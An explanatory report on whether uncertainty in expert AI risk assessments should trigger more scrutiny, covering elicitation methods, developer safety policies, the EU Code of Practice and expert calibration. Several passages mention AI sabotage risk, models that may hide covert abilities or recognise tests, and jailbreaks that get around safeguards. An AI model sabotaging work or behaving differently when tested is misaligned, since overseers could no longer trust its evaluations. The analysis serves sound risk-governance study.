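# Should uncertainty in expert AI risk judgments raise the required level of scrutiny?

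## What is the difference between a high risk and an uncertain risk assessment?

An AI risk assessment is an estimate of how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess them before release, and governments increasingly expect them to. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit all call for risk assessments but leave the method largely open, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. The worst of these harms have never happened, so the assessments rely on expert judgment, and the experts are often unsure.

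An institution that receives an uncertain risk rating can record the uncertainty beside the rating, order a closer look, or treat the system as more dangerous than the rating alone implies. It can err through too much or too little caution. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

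### Risk level, confidence, scrutiny and safeguards

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A risk level is a rating of that combination, given as a number, a range or a tier. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes a tier as a category of expected harm with responses fixed in advance. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats scores on capability tests only as inputs to a risk estimate, because a score doesn't show who would misuse the model, against which targets, or by what route.

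Confidence is how well the evidence, method and agreement among experts support the risk level. It is separate from the probability of harm, so an assessor can be very confident that a risk is tiny. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, recommend grading the knowledge behind an estimate as strong, moderate or weak, using criteria from the risk researchers Flage and Aven. The grade does not measure how well the team did the assessment. A careful team with little data should report weak knowledge, but its assessment may still be better than one from a team with good data and hidden assumptions.

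Scrutiny is how thoroughly a system must be examined. More scrutiny can mean more tests, outside reviewers, or a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Safeguards are measures that reduce harm, such as access limits, misuse filters, and protection against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Scrutiny produces knowledge about a system but doesn't make it less dangerous. That takes safeguards, which may not produce any new knowledge.

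The size of a risk is separate from how confidently it is known, as a medical example shows. Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 patients who underwent a certain operation, and 1,000 of them died. The risk of death is 10%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. Now suppose forty volunteers have taken a new allergy pill without harm, and the pill belongs to a family of mild drugs. Doctors would rate its risk as low, but that rating rests mostly on the pill's resemblance to other drugs, because forty cases without harm are compatible, by the usual statistical standard, with a rate of serious reactions as high as 7%. Doctors would therefore rate the operation as riskier than the pill, even though they are less certain about the pill's risk.

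Some risk researchers include uncertainty in the definition of risk. Wilson and colleagues adopt a definition of risk as uncertainty about, and severity of, the consequences of an activity, and the international standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Under these definitions, "uncertain, therefore riskier" can sound true by definition. But Wilson and colleagues still want assessors to state both a probability and the strength of the knowledge behind it. These two quantities are distinct however risk is defined, and choosing a definition does not determine what an institution should do when the knowledge is weak.

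### Chance and lack of knowledge

Risk analysts distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation that remains even when the conditions are fully known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as people learn more. A policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates both with a six-sided die. An observer has seen one face with a star and two blank faces, and the other three are hidden.

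The observer might estimate the probability of rolling a star at 1/3 from the visible faces. But only one of the six faces certainly has a star, so the evidence positively supports only 1/6, which the brief calls Belief. Four faces could have one, which gives a Plausibility of 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from the hidden faces. If the observer looks at them, Belief and Plausibility both become the ordinary probability, but the next roll is still a matter of chance. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) makes the same point about data in general, which can sharpen an estimate of the odds but can't remove the variability itself.

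A risk level, stated as a probability, already accounts for chance variation in outcomes. Wilson and colleagues show this with hiring software and a common legal yardstick, under which a selection process is unfair if any group's selection rate falls below 80% of the most successful group's rate. Greater variability in a tool's ratio raises the probability of an unfair outcome by more than 60% when the ratio averages 85%, and lowers it when the ratio averages 75%. The probability does not account for a lack of knowledge about the threshold itself, since nobody has shown empirically that 80% marks the onset of unfairness better than 70% or 90% would.

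Most of the uncertainty about advanced AI comes from lack of knowledge. Touzet and colleagues give three reasons: there is little historical data, outside researchers often cannot inspect the models, and developers have no blueprint from which to predict a model's behaviour, because they fit billions or trillions of numbers to data instead of designing it part by part. Further study can reduce some of this ignorance, but Touzet and colleagues expect much of it to persist for as long as developers build models this way, which limits what extra scrutiny can achieve.

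### How expert judgment becomes a number

AI assessors have no record of catastrophes to check their models against, as actuaries do for floods, so they break a feared event into steps and ask experts for the missing numbers, a procedure called structured expert elicitation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, built a risk model for cyberattacks that multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each step, and the damage. To estimate what AI adds, they ask experts how likely a criminal group is to develop a particular piece of malware with access to a model that can solve a given test task but nothing harder. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a confidence between 50% and 100% that the truth lies within the range. The experts discuss their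 answers and estimate again, and a computer simulation samples from the second round to produce a range for total harm. A single risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work. The result summarizes informed belief, and its value depends on how accurately experts judge the limits of their own knowledge, which researchers can measure in other fields. Jackson and colleagues regard elicitation as partly a workaround for tests that do not measure what risk models need, and they warn that relying on it heavily shifts the uncertainty onto subjective judgment.

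### Wide intervals, disagreement and thin evidence

People who call an assessment "uncertain" may mean that one expert gave a wide interval, that several experts disagree, or that everyone agrees on a number supported by little evidence. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Murray and colleagues modelled a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. They estimated a 50% probability that the attackers get their code to run on the victim's machines, with a range from 20% to 90%. This wide range reflects uncertainty about the average success rate, not the luck of any one attack. For a later step, in which the attackers collect confidential files, their best guess was 90%, with a range of only 75% to 95%. Yet they warned that the sources for both estimates were weak, so the narrower range does not show that the second estimate rests on solid evidence.

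Disagreement among experts is different again. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated AI risks anonymously, read one another's reasons, and could then revise their ratings. Assuming business as usual, the panel's average probability that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe (more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) within five years was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval describes uncertainty about the average, so a larger panel with the same mix of opinions would narrow it without making any expert more certain or reducing their disagreement.

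Some disagreements disappear when experts discover that they read a definition differently, and the Delphi rounds exist partly to reveal such differences. Other disagreements are about values. For example, the survey's scale put authoritarian lock-in at the same top level as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues concede that the two may not be equivalent, and no test of an AI model could resolve a dispute over whether they are.

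Agreement is only as reliable as its sources. Jackson and colleagues argue that confidence should rise when risk models with different assumptions converge, and that divergence is also useful because it shows which assumptions drive the result. Murray and colleagues caution that two methods can agree and both be wrong. Five experts who have all read the same test report will probably agree, but their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report. Someone else may also hold the missing evidence. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence about malicious actors.

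A single label such as "confidence: low" hides all this, and a pooled range can too. A wide pooled range may come from five experts who agree but are each unsure, or from five who are each confident but disagree. Different sources of uncertainty also need different remedies. A targeted test may narrow a wide interval, and discussion may settle a disagreement over definitions, but limited evidence calls for new data or access to existing data.

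### Three designs

An institution can connect confidence to its decisions in three ways.

| Design | Effect of low confidence on the risk level | Effect on scrutiny | Effect on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reporting | None | None automatically | None automatically |
| Review trigger | None, unless the review finds something | Deeper examination required | None automatically |
| Raised rating | The system moves up, or the institution treats it as if it had | May increase with the new level | Stricter |

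Risk scientists recommend something close to separate reporting when communicating risk. Wilson and colleagues report some consensus in favour of giving a probability together with a judgment of the strength of knowledge, and CSET urges policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence is for a harmful outcome and how strong it is against one. For safety cases, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend formally assessing confidence, though they knew of no standard method for AI developers. Separate reporting gives the decision-maker the fullest picture, but it also leaves them free to ignore either the probability or the judgment about the evidence.

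A review trigger takes away some of that freedom by requiring closer scrutiny when confidence falls below a set point. The participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper favoured a similar design. They wanted modelers to record the evidence and confidence behind each assumption, and to revise a risk model when the evidence changes substantially, for instance when a developer releases a much more capable system or a core assumption fails. Their design responds to a change in knowledge rather than a lack of it, but in both cases the work can start before anyone has concluded that the danger is greater.

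One way to handle uncertainty is to raise the system's risk rating. Caputo and colleagues propose safety buffers at the boundaries between tiers, so that a borderline system is not placed in too low a tier. The buffers are larger where measurement error is larger and in the more dangerous tiers. (The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also has a safety margin.) Raising the rating protects against underestimates, but unless the institution also publishes the unadjusted figure, readers cannot tell whether "high" means that experts believe the system is dangerous or that they have measured it badly. Jackson and colleagues note that enforcing a threshold may call for upper-bound estimates, while deciding which safeguards to work on first may need only rough or lower-bound ones. A rating raised for enforcement can therefore mislead people who use it to prioritize safeguards. If the experts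 had already raised their estimates out of caution, the institution would also be counting the same uncertainty twice.

The review trigger keeps confidence separate from risk while still letting low confidence have consequences. It depends on separate reporting, since someone has to record confidence before a low value can prompt a review. The review may raise or lower the risk rating, but any change comes from what the review finds, not from the doubt that prompted it. The design doesn't settle whether the system can be released in the meantime. Making release wait for the review provides a temporary safeguard but has its own drawbacks, while going ahead exposes the public to any risk the review might have uncovered.

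### Models A and B

Suppose experts give Model A and Model B each a 1% chance of causing a serious harm. For A, every plausible value lies between 0.5% and 2%. For B, there is a 90% chance that the true figure is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 9.1%, which averages to 1% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 9.1%). The "true figure" is what the experts would estimate if they knew everything a complete examination could show. B's danger might depend on one unresolved fact, such as whether the model can guide a novice through a particular laboratory step.

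The harm would cost 1,000 units, and safeguards that prevent it cost 50. The safeguards are therefore worth their cost when the probability of harm is above 50/1,000, or 5%.

Models A and B have the same estimated risk, 1%, but B's estimate is less certain. Under a criterion in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), when two spreads of possible probabilities have the same average, the more dispersed one represents the greater lack of knowledge, and B's spread is more dispersed. Reporting risk and uncertainty separately would list both models at 1% and mark B's risk as poorly known. A review trigger would leave B at 1% and send it for further tests, while a raised rating would place B above A or impose stricter safeguards on it.

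## What do AI developers and regulators do when they cannot rule a danger out?

AI developers have already had to make decisions about models like Model B, whose danger depends on something nobody has established. Most of their safety policies use capability thresholds, which are defined levels of dangerous ability. When a model reaches a threshold, its developer must apply stronger safeguards. Such a policy also needs a rule for a model that might have reached the threshold. Developers have chosen different rules, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has changed its rule.

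### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of model weights by non-state attackers.

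Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment of a new model if staff found that it was notably more capable than the last model they had examined thoroughly, or that six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. In this assessment, the company had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold. If it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. It would then apply the ASL-3 safeguards and run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4.

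This rule required the company to show that a model was safe. Suppose a score of 100 marks a threshold and a model scores 80. If the score is accurate to within 10 points, the model is clearly below the threshold. If it could be off by 30, the company cannot show that the model is below the threshold and must treat it like a model that scored 110. When the preliminary check finds signs of change, the company examines the model more closely. If it cannot show that the model is below the threshold, it raises the model's rating.

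Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025, when it had to judge whether Claude Opus 4 had reached its CBRN-3 threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on tests that stand in for parts of weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) says the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, but could not rule it out. It also notes that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model gets closer to a threshold.

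The company imposed the full ASL-3 standard anyway. Classifiers, separate AI models trained to recognize dangerous material, began checking what users typed and what Opus 4 wrote, at first only for content about biological weapons. They moderately increased computing costs and sometimes blocked legitimate requests. Anthropic arranged exemptions for vetted users and offered rewards to people who reported universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably get around a model's protections. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including a requirement that two people authorize access and a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held them.

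Anthropic kept the decision reversible by continuing to test Opus 4, and it could remove or adjust the new protections if it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. This is the milder form of a raised rating, because the company added safeguards while stating openly that it had not established the danger. Someone who saw only the label "ASL-3" would not have known that. Besides responding to doubt, Anthropic wanted to have the protections running before it needed them and to start finding their faults early. Those benefits would have remained even if later tests had cleared the model, so the episode is weak evidence that doubt alone justified the protections.

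### The sabotage risk report

A second threshold, AI R&D-4, concerned automated research. A model reached it if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. A model that crossed it would require ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case", a written argument that identifies the main risks from the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend and explains how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels.

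On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It conceded that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It also published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, which examines whether the model might secretly undermine the people and organizations that rely on it. When Anthropic launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to write such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

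This was a review trigger, because low confidence led to more examination but did not change the rating. In practice, it differed little from raising the rating. Anthropic had been running ASL-3 protections on relevant models since May 2025, so crossing the threshold would mainly have added the affirmative case, and the sabotage report covered much of the same ground. The two designs require similar work when the consequence of crossing a threshold is more scrutiny.

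The two announcements do differ in what Anthropic claimed to know. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to show that a model was *sufficiently* far below a threshold. In the February notice, Anthropic said only that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, which can be true even if no one can show that the model is far below it. Anthropic had resolved that kind of doubt about Opus 4 by adding safeguards, but for Opus 4.6 it relied on its own judgment and published more of its reasoning.

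The extra scrutiny improved the argument in the sabotage report but did not change the rating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report with access to an unredacted version. Anthropic sent METR a revised document on March 3, three weeks after the first, and METR (2026) expected the public version to change to match.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, and much of its explanation concerned uncertainty. Anthropic (2026) wrote that fixed capability levels had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected, and that testing could not settle whether a model had reached one. Its main example was biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high either. The company had supported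 a large laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

In these cases Anthropic had applied the safeguards as a precaution. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to convince governments and competitors to act, but it found that its precautions did little to persuade them. It reported that its "internal uncertainty translates into a weak external case" for action across the industry. A company that raises a rating because of its own doubt, without demonstrating a danger, can't expect competitors to accept the expense of the same safeguards.

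Anthropic's two other reasons were that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards Anthropic had in mind for later levels. It cited the research organization RAND, which found that the security needed to stop the most capable state attackers is not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic added that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development.

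Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations call for strong arguments from developers that their systems are safe, and no longer prescribe lists of controls for future levels. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets, not hard commitments. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report explaining the risks of its models, its safeguards, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risks.

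Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, no longer contains the rule applied to Opus 4, which required the company to treat a model as over a threshold when it could not show otherwise. Instead, each Risk Report must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, which is close to separate reporting. The policy does keep the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic introduced because of doubt about Opus 4. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve them for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons.

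One part of the new text resembles a review trigger. For the risk of catastrophic sabotage by an AI system, the industry recommendations allow a fairly simple safety argument while the risk is "merely plausible". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument should have more support, such as tests of whether models can sabotage work unnoticed, monitoring of how the company uses them, and evidence that they do not tend to deceive. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but doesn't guarantee it.

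The rule for outside review works differently. Anthropic must commission an external review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and contains redactions that prevent outsiders from judging its conclusions. The rule does not require a review if the model has only possibly crossed the threshold, although outside scrutiny could help most when the company is unsure. This gap has been partly addressed since April 2026, when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, became able to request a review whatever the model's rating. Anthropic also ran pilot reviews before its rules required any.

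Uncertainty about competitors can even weaken Anthropic's obligations. If the company has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it promises to match their overall level of risk reduction or delay. Without that evidence, neither promise applies, and the company admits that it will often lack the information to tell. It can still choose to pause, as version 3.1 made explicit. Under version 2.2, by contrast, uncertainty about a model's abilities led to more caution.

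Critics regretted the loss of firm commitments, above all the pledge to pause. Defenders of the change can point out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The company also argued that it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would meet them easily, but that the commitment would then have had little substance. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi welcomes how much the company now discloses, but expects developers to change a threshold when a model that seems harmless crosses it. A developer that has revised its thresholds several times can be suspected of doing this even when each revision has a good technical reason.

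METR's objection was narrower and perhaps more damaging. Anthropic had argued in its first Risk Report, of February 2026, that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. That conclusion lowers confidence in the rating but does not show that the risk is higher. According to METR (2026), Anthropic was again preparing changes to the public text in response. Version 3 does not specify what should happen to a model when a reviewer reaches this conclusion.

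### A threshold of two

Whether a model crosses the threshold for automated research can depend heavily on how the threshold is defined. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. It revised the definition again in July, and now asks whether it observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would see without significant help from AI, whether automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase, and whether the trend seems likely to accelerate further. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost would also cross the threshold.

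"Twice the rate" means as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold increase. Double the rate would then mean a factor of about 81 (9 × 9) in one year, not 18. The baseline is a judgment, since nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

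In August 2026 the company reported that it had not reached the threshold but was, as SiliconANGLE quoted it, "less confident in this assessment" than before. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives a fairly detailed example of separate reporting. Its section on misaligned models grades individual claims in words. For example, it rates an unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment in a model as "very unlikely", but grades two of the four supporting arguments only as making it "somewhat unlikely". It then lists limitations, including that models may have stronger covert abilities than the company believes and may recognize tests more often than it expects. Four modest arguments can support a strong combined grade if they fail for different reasons, but a model that recognizes tests could undermine several at once.

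For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had access to a private version of the report and other internal data. It agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's published figure was an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

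A gap of 0.03 is far too small to base the decision on when the baseline is a guess. METR's two findings also show why the difference between risk and confidence matters for thresholds. Reviewers could be fairly confident that the danger was low and still doubt whether the models had crossed the threshold. A rule that applied the heaviest safeguards whenever this was unclear would have treated doubt about the threshold as doubt about the danger.

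On November 10 Anthropic changed its determination, stating in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the card covers one model and the filing covers the company's trajectory. The policy's phrase "observe or expect" allows for this. This is sensible because benchmark trends reveal an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, and Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to recognize one in time.

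Anthropic raised the rating because of a forecast, not as a penalty for low confidence. The change still follows the general course that a review trigger is meant to produce, in which growing doubt leads to closer study and the rating changes for stated reasons. But Anthropic did not attribute the change to METR's work, and outsiders can't test the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR and Anthropic's researchers were also still significantly uncertain how to interpret much of that evidence. Anthropic is still evaluating what the determination implies. Its plans at this threshold include ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, and systematic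 tests of its models' behaviour. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a product is High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. On July 17, 2025, the company launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web, runs code and works with a user's files. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product met the definition of High, but it decided to treat the launch as High as a precaution and activate the associated safeguards, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*.

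This is a raised rating, and it goes further than Anthropic's treatment of Opus 4 because OpenAI applied the name of the higher capability level as well as its safeguards. OpenAI explained its doubt in the system card, but a later list of "High" models would put this one beside models shown to have reached that level. In February 2026, OpenAI also treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity, explaining in the system card that it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

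OpenAI acted differently when a model approached the Critical level. It first announced that the model, Astra, might reach that level in cybersecurity, then gathered more evidence and ran more evaluations. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra met the threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown security holes and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems, with no human directing the individual steps.

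Here an unresolved possibility acted as a review trigger, prompting more tests that supplied the reason for the higher rating. OpenAI could justify Astra's rating with a finding about what the model can do, which it could not do for ChatGPT agent. The question will keep coming up at other levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers evaluations for the Critical level in biology and cybersecurity, and for the High level in AI self-improvement.

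Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds below the capability levels it considers critical. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, defines Critical Capability Levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. The company runs early-warning evaluations with alerts set to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved enough difficult hacking problems to trigger an alert, although Google did not find that it had reached the critical level. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

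An early alert of this kind triggers a review at a safety margin below the threshold. It doesn't change the model's rating, but it gives the company time to learn more and prepare. The margin protects against progress between tests, which is fairly predictable. It protects less against tests that measure the wrong thing, because such a test can miss a model crossing the alert level as easily as one crossing the threshold.

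### The EU's Code of Practice

Developers can sign the European Commission's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, which covers models with "systemic risk" (the most capable general-purpose models), includes several provisions on uncertainty.

In Recital (c) of the chapter's preamble, the signatories recognize that the degree of scrutiny, especially the detail of documentation and reporting, should be proportionate to the systemic risks. On this principle alone, a poorly understood model with a low estimated risk would receive light scrutiny, and the poor understanding would go uncorrected. Recital (g) adds the precautionary principle for risks that still lack the scientific data for a complete assessment. Under it, signatories should consider where current trends in research and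 adoption lead when they identify risks. This adds risks to assess but does not set how severe a developer should presume them to be.

The binding treatment of doubt comes in Measure 4.1. A signatory must define risk tiers for each systemic risk, in terms that it can measure and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one tier must lie above what the model has reached. (For some less standard risks it may use other criteria.) It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, and must include a safety margin in that decision. The margin has to suit the risk and take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

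- the sources of the risk, for instance if the model's capabilities improve after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, for instance if the tests failed to draw out the model's full abilities, or in view of the "historical accuracy of similar assessments";
- the safeguards, for instance if users find ways around them.

Under the phrase about historical accuracy, the margin a developer must leave depends partly on how accurate its past estimates were. Suppose the highest acceptable probability of some harm is 5%, and a team's comparable estimates have been too low by up to a factor of three. Dividing the limit by three gives a working limit of about 1.7%, so an estimate of 2% would fail, though it would have passed without the margin. A team with a better record could use a smaller divisor. Toxicologists have long divided safe doses by uncertainty factors in a similar way.

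The Code prescribes no such formula, and a developer may find it hard to produce one. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure of training scale adjusted for efficiency. It dropped the figure in October 2024. Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. A record of past accuracy can also be hard to produce, because no one can score an assessment until they learn the truth about the danger.

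A margin is a form of raised rating, and the Code reduces the main drawback of raised ratings by requiring documentation. For each model, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable, details the margin, and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The regulator can therefore see the estimate and the adjustment separately.

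Under Measure 4.2, a developer that can't find the risks acceptable may not simply proceed. It can add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, or carry out another round of assessment. In an uncertain case, the developer can therefore lower the risk with more safeguards or gather better evidence, which can justify a smaller margin. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluation unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed assessment, or the developer has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. A model whose safety relative to earlier ones is unclear therefore gets outside scrutiny by default, which goes somewhat further than recital (c).

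### Who has to prove what

A law can also settle an uncertain case by presuming an answer. Under Article 51 of the AI Act (2024), the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and a model with such capabilities is classified as having systemic risk. The number of operations is a poor direct measure of danger, but it works as a basis for the presumption because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the finished model.

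A developer can rebut the presumption. When it notifies the Commission that its model has passed the compute threshold, Article 52 allows it to argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the developer does not substantiate its arguments well enough, the Commission rejects them and the model keeps its classification. The developer of a model classified as posing systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The presumption therefore brings both scrutiny and safeguards. It resembles the rule Anthropic applied to Opus 4, except that the trigger is compute rather than an inconclusive test. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but it must first find that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

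In early December 2026, three major proposals on frontier AI were before members of the US Congress, and none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. They would divide the burden of proof differently. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. An unresolved question could then keep the model off the market, so the developer would have the stronger reason to resolve it. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have to make more of the case for intervention. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain harms their models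 cause. The evaluators would narrow the gap between what developers know and what the government knows, and liability would give developers a financial reason to investigate their own doubts.

A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, would have put the burden of proof more firmly on the government. To block a model, officials would have had to show a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Under that standard, Claude Opus 4 could have gone on sale in May 2025 without any ASL-3 protections, because even Anthropic, with full access to the model, could not establish that it was dangerous. Under a strict approval rule, the same uncertainty could have kept it off the market until the tests were complete. Nine months later, Anthropic still had no clear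 answer on biological risks.

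## How well do experts know how uncertain they are?

A review trigger acts on the confidence that experts report, so it can be only as reliable as those reports. Nobody can yet check them for AI catastrophes, but in other fields researchers have asked experts for ranges around unknown quantities and later compared the ranges with the true values. A calibrated expert's 90% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time, but most experts' intervals in these tests contained it much less often.

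### Cooke's classical model

The largest collection of such tests comes from the classical model, a method for scoring experts and combining their judgments that the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. It is named after classical hypothesis testing, which its scores are based on. In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) explain the method and report how experts have performed under it.

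Each expert answers two kinds of questions. Target questions are those the institution needs answered but cannot settle with data. Calibration questions come from the same field, and the analysts know the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. A forthcoming official report is a good source of calibration questions. General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, work poorly because experts do no better on them than other people and their scores don't predict how they perform in their own field.

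The expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every quantity. The true value has a 5% chance of falling below the 5th percentile, an equal chance of falling above or below the 50th (the median), and a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th. The 5th and 95th percentiles enclose a 90% interval.

The analysts then compare the calibration answers with the truth. Suppose three of an expert's ten 90% intervals miss, when on average only one should. If each interval really had a 90% chance of containing the truth, the probability of three or more misses would be 0.07. It would be 0.01 for four or more and 0.002 for five or more. This probability is a P-value, the chance that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. The classical model uses a P-value as the expert's statistical accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

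The full score also takes account of where the truth fell inside and outside each interval. The three percentiles divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. For N questions, Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, compute

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the expected share of answers in each range and sᵢ is the actual share. The score is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a value at least this large, which the analysts find from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

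This formula penalizes one-sided errors, so an expert who keeps underestimating a danger scores worse than one who errs equally often in both directions. Suppose that out of ten true answers, two fall below the expert's 5th percentile, four between the 5th and the median, three between the median and the 95th, and one above the 95th. The score is about 0.31. If all three answers outside the 5th-to-95th range fall above the 95th instead, the score drops to about 0.06.

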